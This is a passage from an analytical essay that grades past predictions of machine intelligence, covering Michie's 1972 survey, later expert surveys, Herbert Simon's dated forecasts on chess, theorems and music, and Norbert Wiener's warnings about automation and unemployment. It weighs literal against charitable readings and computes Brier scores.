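Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, collected far more opinions than the dataset has from that period. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One question asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom read these figures from his graph:

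| Answer | Number | Running total as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 17 | 29% |
| 50 years | 19 | 60% |
| More than 50 years | 25 | 100% |

The sources disagree about how many people took part in Michie's survey. Grace gives 63, as does AI Impacts in its comparison of old and new predictions, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* gives 67. Michie himself wrote "sixty-seven", so 67 people were polled. Müller and Bostrom label the figures from the graph as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62. They are probably numbers of people, because dividing them by 62 gives roughly the percentages that Muehlhauser took from another publication of the results. About five people therefore seem to have skipped the question, which may explain the figure of 63.

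AI Impacts was unsure whether Michie had run the poll himself. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) shows from archives that he had. Michie wrote the questionnaire for a conference he organised on Lake Como in June 1972, where he gave each participant one copy for the first day and another for the last. He later sent it to the 67 computer scientists.

The median answer was 50 years, but this is imprecise because the form offered nothing between 20 and 50, so someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose one or the other. Even so, the respondents were clearly less optimistic than the six early forecasters. If the people who answered "50 years" had expectations spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, about 39 per cent of all respondents expected AI within 30 years. The chance that six people picked at random from such a group would all expect it that soon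 is less than 1 in 200.

Timing may explain part of the difference, since most of the six wrote before 1971 and the survey came after some early disappointments. But Michie's respondents were not especially optimistic by later standards. AI Impacts compared the survey with ten others taken since 2005, and only two of the eleven had a longer median wait. In 1972, about 70 per cent of those who answered expected to wait more than twenty years for thinking machines, so the idea that everyone in early AI expected them sooner is wrong for that year.

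Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. A grader can use these answers to judge how unusual a warning about machines was at the time.

### Surveys and public statements

People who answer a survey differ from people who volunteer a prediction, and the earlier discussion of publication bias gives reasons to expect earlier dates from the volunteers. AI Impacts tested this by comparing seven surveys with public statements from similar groups of people. Four of the comparisons gave a clear difference:

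| Survey | Median in survey | Median in similar statements | Survey is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | 11 years later |
| Kruel's interviews, general-AI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI-09 conference | 2040 | 2033 | 7 years later |
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 | 23 years later |

AI Impacts concluded that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than statements do. The four differences average about ten years, but they are weak evidence for that conclusion. Kruel's interviews are in both the dataset of statements and the list of surveys, so the first two rows partly compare forecasts with themselves, and the AGI-09 survey had only 21 respondents.

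The real gap could also be larger, because dates coded from public statements are only upper limits on when people expected AI, while survey respondents usually give the year they expect it.

One of the other three surveys may also belong with those that gave later dates. For AI@50, a conference held in 2006, AI Impacts gives a median of 2056, which is within the range of similar statements. Müller and Bostrom obtained the conference's results, in which 123 people were asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 19 per cent chose 50 years or less, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and 41 per cent chose "never". If AI Impacts used this question, 2056 is only the earliest the median could be.

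The statements also come from few sources. The three groups that Muehlhauser identified (the earliest AI scientists, the 1990s futurists and Kruel's interviewees) supplied 46 of the 65 forecasts, or 71 per cent. He lists another 29 as "other", but only 19 forecasts remain.

Kruel interviewed people as varied as a mathematician, a historian and a neurobiologist, but he asked them nearly the same questions within two years. Muehlhauser finds it tempting to treat the interviews as a survey. If they are one, more than a third of the dataset is a single poll from 2011 and 2012, and a cluster of dates in it may show only what people were thinking in those years.

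### Which dates have passed

By December 2026, many of the dates in these sources had passed, but not all of them can be graded:

| Forecast | Date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of AI researchers writing before 2000 | 1988 | False on any definition |
| "50 years" in Michie's survey | 2022 | False, unless the definition is very loose |
| Median of all forecasts made before 2000 | 2024 | Depends on the definition |
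| Armstrong's median for the whole dataset | 2030 | Not due |
| AI Impacts' median for the whole dataset | 2037 | Not due |

When a group's median date passes, at least half of the group's predicted dates have passed. The first row covers only seven people. Grace noted in January 2015 that almost three-quarters of the answers in Michie's survey had not yet been proved wrong. The "50 years" answers came due in 2022, so only the "more than 50 years" answers, given by 40 per cent of respondents, have still not been proved wrong.

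Armstrong and Sotala defined AI as a machine "capable of human-comparable cognitive performance". Today's systems do better than most people at many kinds of intellectual work but still fail at some things that most people find easy. A grader who looks at overall ability could say that human-level AI has arrived, while one who requires a machine to match people at every mental task could say that it hasn't. Neither the dataset's definition nor Michie's phrase "adult human level" settles which grader is right.

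Deciding whether human-level AI has arrived would change the verdict on nearly every forecaster. If it arrived in 2026, the 19 people who answered "50 years" in 1972 were only four years out, and those who answered "more than 50 years" were right. Forecasters who named dates such as 2051 or 2101 would be wrong because their dates were too late, which could not have been true of any of the 15 forecasts counted as failed in 2012. If it hasn't arrived, the errors of forecasters whose dates have passed are still growing, and the later dates could still prove correct.

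### Questions written to be graded

More recent surveys try to avoid these problems by defining the event and asking for probabilities. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. They avoided the phrase "human-level" and asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert still objected that nobody could say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", since it could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions most people work in.

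The median respondent gave such a machine a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Michie's respondents apparently gave only a number of years, so a grader can't tell whether someone who answered "20 years" was nearly certain or guessing. With three probabilities, a grader can calculate a Brier score for each date. If the machine did not exist by 2022, the 10 per cent forecast scores 0.01.

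*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents gave probabilities for various milestones. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

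Other respondents answered a question about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks and the two events seem almost identical. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think harder about the obstacles. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

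The form of the question also mattered. Some researchers were given a probability and asked for a year, while others were given a year and asked for a probability. For machines that could do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. These differences make it risky to compare Michie's median with a modern one, because a change of wording can move the date by decades even when the people and the year are the same.

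Even a careful definition can be hard to apply. In the 2023 survey, a task was "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, should it choose to. A laboratory's success shows that the task is feasible, but if nobody has tried, the grader has to guess what would have happened. Turing's forecast that a program for the imitation game would be possible raises the same problem.

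Predictions about narrow tasks are much easier to judge than predictions about human-level AI. A 2016 survey asked 352 experts when AI would reach specific milestones, and by 2023 some of the predicted dates had passed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found the experts' answers remarkably accurate. They had correctly expected AI to be writing high-school history essays by then. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90 per cent confidence range, because AI had not yet done it.

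## Herbert Simon's forecasts, graded

Simon put dates on five of his best-known forecasts and hedged none of them, so they are much easier to grade than Good's or Minsky's. He later graded his own forecasts and rated them highly.

### The talk of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Simon predicted four developments within ten years. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". A computer would write music that critics accepted as "possessing considerable aesthetic value". Most theories in psychology would be programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

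Conversable Economist reprints the forecast without its last six words. Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a RAND Corporation paper attacking AI research, quotes the whole sentence. Without those words, any theory a psychologist stated in prose would count as a "qualitative statement", and the forecast could hardly have failed.

Quotations also tend to omit what Simon said about his evidence. He warned the audience that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one designed small electric motors, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. His main example was the Logic Theorist, which he had written with Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw. It searched for proofs in logic, using rules of thumb to choose which steps to try. According to Dreyfus,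 it proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the forecasts about the theorem and the music, and added that existing programs needed "only moderate extrapolation" to fulfill them. A grader should count each forecast only once.

### Chess

The chess forecast can reasonably be graded as true if, by 14 November 1967, a computer either held the world title or could beat the champion in a match. The second criterion covers the case where the rules barred computers from competing. Simon's wording implies that only the rules could stop a machine from winning the title, so he was predicting a machine strong enough to win it. A very literal grader might still say that the forecast was never tested if computers were barred. No program in 1967 was close to beating the champion, so the forecast was false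 by either criterion. Allowing 50 per cent more time would move the deadline only to 1972.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, 39 and a half years after the talk and about four times as long as Simon allowed. Crocker (1997) objected in an online forum post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, that Deep Blue would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for the championship, because IBM had tuned it to beat one man. A grader who accepts this objection could instead use 2006, when Deep Fritz, a program on general sale, beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik. The forecast would then have taken 4.9 times as long as Simon allowed. Read literally, it has still not come true, because no computer has held the human title.

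Simon made a much better chess forecast later. In *Herbert A. Simon*, a 1994 interview for the magazine *Omni*, Stewart asked him whether he stood by his predictions. Simon replied that he had been "off by a factor of four" on chess and that it would take 40 years, not 10. Forty years from 1957 is 1997, so he named the right year three years in advance. Other experts were still wrong in 1996. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott admitted that after Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue, he had told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans.

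### An important new theorem

The theorem forecast is fulfilled only if a computer finds the proof on its own, the result is new, and mathematicians consider it important. The Logic Theorist's proofs do not qualify because the theorems were already in *Principia Mathematica*.

The best-known candidate from before the deadline was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, a theorem known as the *pons asinorum*. The usual school proof adds a line down the middle of the triangle, while this one compares the triangle with its own mirror image. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby wrote that a program had discovered this proof and that the greatest mathematicians had missed it for two thousand years. Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus had published it in about AD 300.

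The proof may not even have come from a computer. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, wrote that Minsky had devised some rules for proving geometry theorems, and that people applying the rules by hand in 1956 had found the proof before anyone had written a program. Later retellings credited the discovery to a computer. The proof was therefore old, elementary and probably found by hand, a year before Simon made his forecast. With no better candidate, the forecast was false in 1967 on either reading.

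The year the forecast came true depends on how much of the work the computer has to do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, but they planned the proof themselves and used a computer to check a large number of cases. *The Mechanization of Mathematics* gives the date as 10 December 1996, when the *New York Times* reported, under a headline about "reasoning power", that William McCune's program had proved the Robbins conjecture. This question about the axioms of logic had been open since the 1930s. The 1996 date is 39 years after the talk, or 3.9 times the ten years Simon predicted.

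A critic could object that few people outside logic cared about the Robbins conjecture, but the Navier–Stokes problem, solved in 2026, is one of the most famous in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved it in 88 hours by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

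The strictest grader might also require the computer to discover what the theorem says, since Simon wrote "discover and prove". *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026) reports a result that seems to meet this test. It concerns the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, whose standard method takes about n log n steps for n data points. OpenAI proved that, in the usual model of such calculations, about n√(log n) steps are enough and no method can use fewer. A person or a computer had to find that answer before it could be proved. On this reading, the forecast came true in 2026, after 6.9 times the interval Simon predicted.

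### Music and psychology

Simon predicted that critics would accept computer-composed music as having considerable aesthetic value. He told Stewart that the forecast had come true, and cited two works composed with a computer at the University of Illinois, the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*. He had played records of them, without saying what they were, to several professional musicians, who found them "aesthetically interesting".

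Hiding the composer's identity was a good precaution, but the test was less demanding than the forecast. Simon chose the listeners himself, they were musicians and not necessarily critics, and music can be interesting without having considerable aesthetic value. In the 1957 talk, Simon also said that the Illinois computer was already composing music and that "a competent judge" had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. If that is enough to make the forecast true, it had already come true when he made it.

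A literal grader should therefore mark the music forecast unproven in 1967, while a charitable one can mark it true but should give Simon almost no credit for foresight. It is also hard to say when a computer first met the original standard. *The Mechanization of Mathematics* notes that Simon set a lower standard for music than for mathematics or chess, and that music turned out to be easier to computerise than mathematics. This suggests a date before 1996, but not a particular year.

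To grade the psychology forecast properly, someone would have to sample the theories in psychology journals from 1967 and count how many were programs or statements about programs. Simon did not offer a count. He told Stewart that people "could quibble about the word *most*", but said that psychologists widely accepted his General Problem Solver and several other programs. However, these programs were not most of the theories in a field that also studies child development, personality and mental illness.

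Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon as insisting that programs that simulate human thought are themselves psychological theories, just as systems of equations are theories in physics. This helps a grader decide which theories count, but the forecast also required them to be a majority. That was almost certainly false in 1967, and there is no good evidence that it has become true since. A charitable grader can say that Simon was right about the direction, since programs did become an accepted kind of theory.

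### "Any work that a man can do"

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of the future, Simon wrote the sentence that critics quote most often, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He reprinted the essay in 1965, and a grader who uses that date will set the deadline at 1985 instead of 1980, though the forecast was false in both years.

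Simon's sentence begins with "Technologically", and the next one begins with "Economically". He expected that people would still have jobs even if machines could do everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or make two repairs in an hour, and a person can write one report or make one repair. The machine is faster at both, but it could write five reports in the time it takes to make one repair, while the person could write only one. So if machines are scarce, it makes sense to leave the repairs to people.

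Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in work on "relatively rough" parts of the environment, such as some manual jobs and operating earth-moving equipment. He added some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving and services that require meeting face to face. He also expected people to spend somewhat less time on an organisation's daily work and more on maintaining the system that did it.

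A grader therefore cannot refute the technical claim by pointing out that people still have jobs. The evidence has to be about what machines can do. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about "any work", and Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) provides several. Epoch, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, so its staff can do work that these models cannot. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

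Physical work adds many more counterexamples. Robots weld car bodies, and driverless cars carry passengers in some cities, but no robot can do the whole job of a plumber, a roofer or a care worker. The technical claim is therefore still false after 66 years, 3.3 times the interval Simon allowed.

The economic half of the forecast did much better. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, found that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well". He is a sympathetic grader, because his own argument reaches much the same conclusion. A forecast of no change would also have correctly predicted that people would still be driving diggers in 1980. But Simon deserves some credit for including hands, eyes and legs in his list of human advantages alongside the brain, because people were still mending pipes in 2026, when machines were already proving major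 theorems. The weakest item on his list is now the brain as a "flexible general-purpose problem-solving device", since language models compete with people at that.

### The "visible future"

Simon ended the 1957 forecasts with an undated one. He said that in "a visible future" the range of problems that machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". In the same passage he said that machines could already think, learn and create, but a grader should leave that claim out of the score because it was about 1957.

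If the phrase meant a few decades, as Muehlhauser suggests, the forecast had failed by about 1990, when no machine could handle anything like the full range of human problems. The verdict for 2026 depends on what "handle" means. If it means making a reasonable attempt, language models come close, because people can give them problems on almost any subject that can be put into words. If it means doing the work as well as a competent person, Epoch's results show that they fall short, and machines are even further from handling problems that require manual skill.

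The score depends much more on which of the two meanings of "handle" Simon intended than on the assumed median wait for success. With a constant hazard and a median wait of 20 years, the claim implies a 91 per cent chance of success within the 69 years from 1957 to 2026. Its Brier score is then 0.01 if it has come true and 0.83 if it has not. With a median wait of 30 years, the scores are 0.04 and 0.64.

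### The verdicts

In this table, the delay is the number of years the event took divided by the number Simon allowed:

| Forecast | Deadline | Literal verdict at deadline | Charitable verdict at deadline | When it came true | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 1967 | False | False | 1997, or 2006 on a stricter test | 4.0 or 4.9 |
| Important new theorem | 1967 | False | False | 1996, or 2026 on a stricter test | 3.9 or 6.9 |
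| Music of considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Unproven | True, but already true in 1957 | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Most psychological theories as programs | 1967 | False | Right direction, wrong amount | Not yet | More than 6.9 |
| Machines capable of any work | 1980 | False | False | Not yet | More than 3.3 |
| People keep an advantage in some jobs | 1980 | True | True | On time | 1 |
| Machines handle the full range of human problems | None | Cannot be graded | False by about 1990 | Disputed | No interval |

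The first two rows are too few to show that Simon's forecasts generally take four times as long as he predicted, a rule that would put "any work" at 2040. The theorem fits that rule only if the grader chooses 1996.

### Dreyfus's attack

Dreyfus published his report in December 1965, almost two years before the first deadline. He suggested that AI researchers meet in November 1967 "to measure their vision against reality", and argued that they were badly behind. In October 1960 a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. He wrote that no program could yet play "even amateur chess".

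The table fully supports Dreyfus on the accuracy of the chess and theorem forecasts, but he was wrong about how fast chess programs were improving. While his report was in press, a program written at MIT by Richard Greenblatt beat him. Papert, who also worked at MIT, emphasized this defeat. But a program that can beat an amateur is still very far from the world championship, and Papert was writing in January 1968, two months after Simon's deadline had passed. He defended Simon's honesty but did not try to defend the forecast.

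Dreyfus had questioned that honesty, accusing Simon of keeping quiet about the program's failures and then publishing a 1962 article that made the chess forecast seem "almost realized". Papert replied that the article was about people, not computers. Simon had given people written rules, which he called a program, and tested whether the rules led to the right moves in certain positions from chess books. Four months later, Newell, Shaw and Simon called the existing chess programs "mediocre" in print. Dreyfus quotes that description a few pages after his accusation, which makes the charge of concealment hard to believe.

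Dreyfus also mentions a Russian cyberneticist who called Simon's ten-year estimate for chess "conservative". This suggests that Simon's error partly reflected optimism that was common in the field.

### Simon's defence

Simon never accepted that the forecasts had failed. In 1994 he told Stewart that everything except chess had happened within ten years. In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport asked him where he had published the chess prediction. Simon replied by calling the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

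The table does not support him, partly because he had changed the wording. In the interview, he said a computer would prove a "significant" theorem, where the original forecast said it would "discover and prove" an "important new" one. He also dropped the critics and the considerable value from the music forecast, leaving only "aesthetic interest". He may have been summarising from memory, but both changes make the forecasts easier to fulfil. He didn't name the theorem he had in mind, and Stewart didn't ask him which one he meant.

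Simon also had what he called an "alibi" for chess. He had thought the subject so exciting that researchers would put far more effort into it than they did. He may well have believed this in 1957, when he based the forecasts partly on the speed of research. But he clearly knew how to add a condition, since he made the forecast conditional on the rules of competition, and he did not add one about effort.

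Even Simon's own verdicts would not give him a very good score. He stated the forecasts flatly, so this calculation assumes he was 90 per cent confident in each. If three of the four came true, as he claimed, his average Brier score is 0.21, only slightly better than the baseline of 0.25. The literal verdicts give him 0.81 if the unproven music forecast is left out, and counting it as a success improves the score only to 0.61.

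## Norbert Wiener's warnings, graded

Unlike Simon, who dated most of his forecasts, Wiener made most of his conditional. Between 1947 and 1964 he repeated the same few warnings with different conditions, so a grader has to choose one version to assess, and that choice sometimes determines the verdict.

### Ten statements

Wiener's most specific forecast is in a letter of August 1949 to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, available online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949). A large company had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control machinery. He refused to help, and told Reuther that a cheap computer connected to instruments and motors would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees". A year later, Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, made the same argument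 to the general public. These texts and his other writings contain at least ten statements that a grader can try to check:

| Source | Statement | Date | Hedge | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Warren Weaver, 1947 | Mechanical translation is premature | The present | "Seems" | None |
| *Cybernetics*, 1948 | A better understanding of society is unlikely to outweigh the concentration of power | None | "A very slight hope" | None |
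| Letter to Reuther, 1949 | Automation will cause an unemployment crisis | 10 to 20 years, or 2 in a war | "A guess" | Industry stays as it is |
| *The Human Use of Human Beings*, 1950 and 1954 | The new machines will "come into their own" | 10 to 20 years, or under 5 in a war | "A rough estimate" | No violent political change |
| The same | They will cause worse unemployment than the 1930s | After they arrive | None | Industry pursues quick profits |
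| The same, 1954 text | A chess machine looking about two moves ahead would reach a high amateur level, perhaps master level | None | "Conjecture", "possibly" | Someone builds it |
| *Science* article, 1960 | A learning machine could win a war on points and ruin the country it fought for | None | "More than likely", "may" | Its rules for victory are wrong |
| The same | A machine with a badly stated purpose will produce bad results | None | "To be expected" | Nobody can stop it in time |
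| *U.S. News* interview, 1964 | Computers will store data in substances like genes | "The next decade or so" | "My hunch" | None |
| *God and Golem, Inc.*, 1964 | Automation is already causing unemployment | The present | None | None |

Nobody can grade the statement from *Cybernetics*, because there is no common scale for weighing understanding against power.

### What changed between editions

Most readers now know *The Human Use of Human Beings* from the revised edition of 1954. Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint, compared it with the first edition, in which Wiener announced a "protest against this inhuman use of human beings". In the revision, Wiener organised the book around a philosophical theme, the role of chance in modern science, and most of his attacks on American politics disappeared. Heims was not surprised that a publisher would prefer the change, given the political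 climate of 1954.

The revision also removed a passage in which Wiener discussed America's dependence on other countries for oil, copper and tin, and the possibility of an energy crisis if new inventions did not prevent one. Given the oil shock of 1973, this looks like one of his better forecasts, and a grader who reads only the 1954 text will miss it.

Wiener also added a hopeful paragraph. He had met business managers at two large meetings, found many of them aware of the social dangers, and no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic" as in 1950. But he kept his estimate of ten to twenty years. The *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* of 18 August 1950, which Afflictor reprints, quotes the same estimate, five-year figure for a war and comparison with the 1930s. A grader should therefore count from 1950 and set the deadline at 1970, since counting from the revised edition would give Wiener four extra years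 for a forecast he had only reprinted.

The *Eagle* also quoted Wiener as expecting a "decade or more of ruin and despair". In the corresponding 1954 passage, he wrote of a "transitional period of disastrous confusion" without saying how long it would last. Either he softened the claim or the reporter took the "decade" phrase from somewhere else, so a grader should log it as the newspaper's quotation.

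### Chess, translation and memory

In the 1954 text, Wiener described a chess program that would examine every possibility two moves ahead and choose the best resulting position. Claude Shannon had proposed a better version, which would weigh factors such as control of the board and look further ahead when a piece was under attack. Wiener accepted Shannon's conjecture that this version would play at "a high amateur level and even possibly of a master level".

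By 1960, Wiener was reporting that learning machines played "a fair amateur game at chess". This overstated their ability, since a ten-year-old beginner beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program that October. Programs reached a high amateur level in the 1970s, but by searching much further ahead than two moves. The conjecture is right about the level and probably wrong about how little calculation it would take. Wiener also said perfect chess was hopeless for any machine, which remains true but was an easy forecast.

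In the same article, Wiener reported that some of his friends who worked on chess programs expected a machine to play master chess in 10 to 25 years, which means between 1970 and 1985. They were right, since Belle became the first machine to earn the American title of master in 1983. Wiener deserves no credit for the forecast itself, because he added that he was not a chess expert and did "not venture to make any such predictions", but he deserves some for his judgement in recognising the limits of his expertise and quoting well-informed people.

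Wiener's doubts about translation date from 1947, when Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation asked him whether a computer could translate. Wiener replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague, and their emotional associations too extensive, for a mechanical scheme to be very promising. He thought it premature to mechanise language much beyond reading devices for the blind.

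Wiener was right about the timing. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and funding collapsed. His reason, that words have vague boundaries, was less sound, because the boundaries are still vague and machines now translate between most major languages well enough for everyday use. He was correct for decades if the grader scores only the word "premature", but wrong if the grader treats his argument as a claim about what machines could ever do. The first reading is fairer because he limited his conclusion to the present.

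The least known of his dated forecasts is also the clearest failure. In February 1964 he told U.S. News & World Report that the brain probably stored memories in nucleic acids, the family of substances that includes DNA. He had a hunch that "the next decade or so will see this used technically" in computers, perhaps with light of particular wavelengths to read and write the data. No computer of the mid-1970s had such a memory. Researchers have since stored digital files in DNA, but ordinary computers still don't use it. If "hunch" is read as "probable", which Kent put at 75 per cent, the forecast would score 0.56.

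Asked in the interview whether machines were becoming smarter, Wiener said many people believed "this is going to happen within a decade or so". "This" must mean more sophisticated machines, which did arrive, because he said later in the interview that machines would "certainly not for a long time, if ever" learn more than people. A critic could misread the answer as a failed forecast of superhuman machines by about 1974, since the interviewer had just asked about machines smarter than people.

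### When the automatic factory arrived

Wiener predicted the arrival of the machines separately from the unemployment they would cause, so one prediction could be right and the other wrong. He described the machines in detail, with a computer reading thermometers, photoelectric cells and other instruments, then operating valves, clutches and tools.

Some of these details can be checked. Computers in the early 1950s cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Wiener thought a smaller one for factory control would cost "no more than a few thousand dollars" in moderate-scale production. In 1965 the PDP-8, a small computer that many factories used, sold for $18,000, and by the early 1970s similar machines cost less than $10,000. That is a good forecast, and later writers seldom quote it. He was less successful with components. He expected electrical devices and vacuum tubes to become standard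 in control equipment, but transistors soon replaced the tubes.

Wiener also predicted that "judgment-replacing" machinery would not reach the corner grocery or the corner garage, because such small businesses could not afford it. This held well past 1970, but it is false now because even a small shop can use software to decide what to reorder.

Wiener thought his main forecast had come true early. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), he wrote that the automata he had barely forecast "have come into their own", the same phrase he had used for his ten-to-twenty-year estimate. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who had worked at IBM, disagreed. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he wrote that the automatic factory as Wiener had imagined it was "still not fully realized".

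People who disagree about whether Wiener's machines had "come into their own" by 1970 are probably using different standards. By 1961 computers were controlling some oil refineries and chemical plants, and General Motors had installed an industrial robot. If the phrase is read charitably to mean that such machines were working in several industries, Wiener was right. But his example in the letter to Reuther was a car assembly line without employees. No such line existed in 1970, and car makers still employ people to assemble cars, so the forecast is false on the reading his example supports.

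### Unemployment worse than the 1930s

Wiener's unemployment forecast has the highest stakes and is the easiest to measure. He wrote that it was "perfectly clear" automation would cause unemployment that made the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". American unemployment reached about 25 per cent in 1933. From 1959 to 1974, a period that covers every deadline in the letter and both editions, the official annual average rate never rose above 7 per cent, and in 1969 it was 3.5 per cent.

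In the letter, Wiener guessed that a critical situation was "bound to arise under any condition in some ten to twenty years". That puts the crisis between 1959 and 1969, and the forecast was false by that deadline. An admirer relying on the book alone could say that the forecast is still open, because the book gives a date for the machines but not for the unemployment.

Wiener's Brier score depends on which phrase in his sentence the grader converts into a probability. "Bound to arise" suggests near certainty, and Kent's 93 per cent gives a score of 0.86. "A guess" suggests much less confidence, and 60 per cent gives 0.36. Both scores are worse than the baseline of 0.25.

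For the wartime forecast, the problem is deciding whether its condition was met. In the letter, Wiener said that if war made it urgent to replace workers who had joined the forces, mass unemployment "might well" follow within two years. Time's *Come the Revolution* reported that he gave managers a similar warning, in which a third world war would bring the crisis. The Korean War began ten months after the letter. America drafted large numbers of men and fought Chinese troops, but unemployment fell to about 3 per cent. The forecast is best graded as untested, because the book specifies a war with "a major power like Russia" that strained the labour supply, and Wiener described that war before the fighting in Korea began. A looser grader could count Korea and mark the forecast wrong.

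Wiener was right that automation would put many people out of work. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* credits him with this, noting that more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs to automation in a first wave beginning in the 1960s. It also finds that automation doesn't seem to have raised unemployment nearly as much over the long run. Wiener later judged his own prediction in the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, calling unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural". This was fair in that some existed, but he didn't distinguish it from the catastrophe he had predicted in 1950.

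Afflictor's blogger introduced the old newspaper story by saying that Wiener's automated America never arrived, "until maybe now". Evidence from 2026 is irrelevant to Wiener's score if his forecast expired in 1970. If the forecast is still open, the evidence is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

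None of this comes close to the 1930s, so the forecast would be unfulfilled even if its deadline had not passed. Treating it as undated, with a median wait of 20 years, gives a score of 0.86 after 76 years. A median wait of 100 years improves the score to 0.17, but Wiener's own estimate rules out that assumption. The studies could show only that he identified a real pressure on jobs, and that part of his forecast was never disputed.

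### Warnings that people act on

Wiener's defenders can also argue that he wrote to Reuther to prevent the crisis, and that people may have averted it by listening to him. Someone who checks only the outcome can't tell a warning that worked from a false alarm.

The strength of this defence depends on how likely it was that people would act in time and that their action would work. Call that chance *a*. Suppose a grader first thinks a warning is as likely to be right as wrong, that a right warning leads to disaster unless people act effectively, and that a wrong one never does. If no disaster happens, the probability that the warning was right is

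a / (1 + a).

If *a* is 80 per cent, the probability falls only from 50 to 44 per cent, so the quiet outcome is weak evidence against the warning. If *a* is 10 per cent, the probability falls to 9 per cent.

*a* seems low for Wiener's forecast. He asked Reuther to form a policy, and suggested that the unions could either help to make the machines and keep the profits or try to suppress the idea completely. The unions did neither. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes how Reuther instead bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would have reduced employers' incentive to replace workers with machines, and later called for federal job training and help for distressed communities. These measures may have eased the losses, but they were far too small to have prevented unemployment of 25 per cent. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*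 also finds that Wiener's approaches to labour never led to the coordinated planning he wanted.

More likely, Wiener misjudged how the economy would respond. He compared automatic machines to slave labour and argued that anyone competing with slaves must accept the conditions of slaves. The comparison fits a worker who can do only what the machine does, but it leaves out the new jobs that appear when goods become cheaper and people spend the savings on something else.

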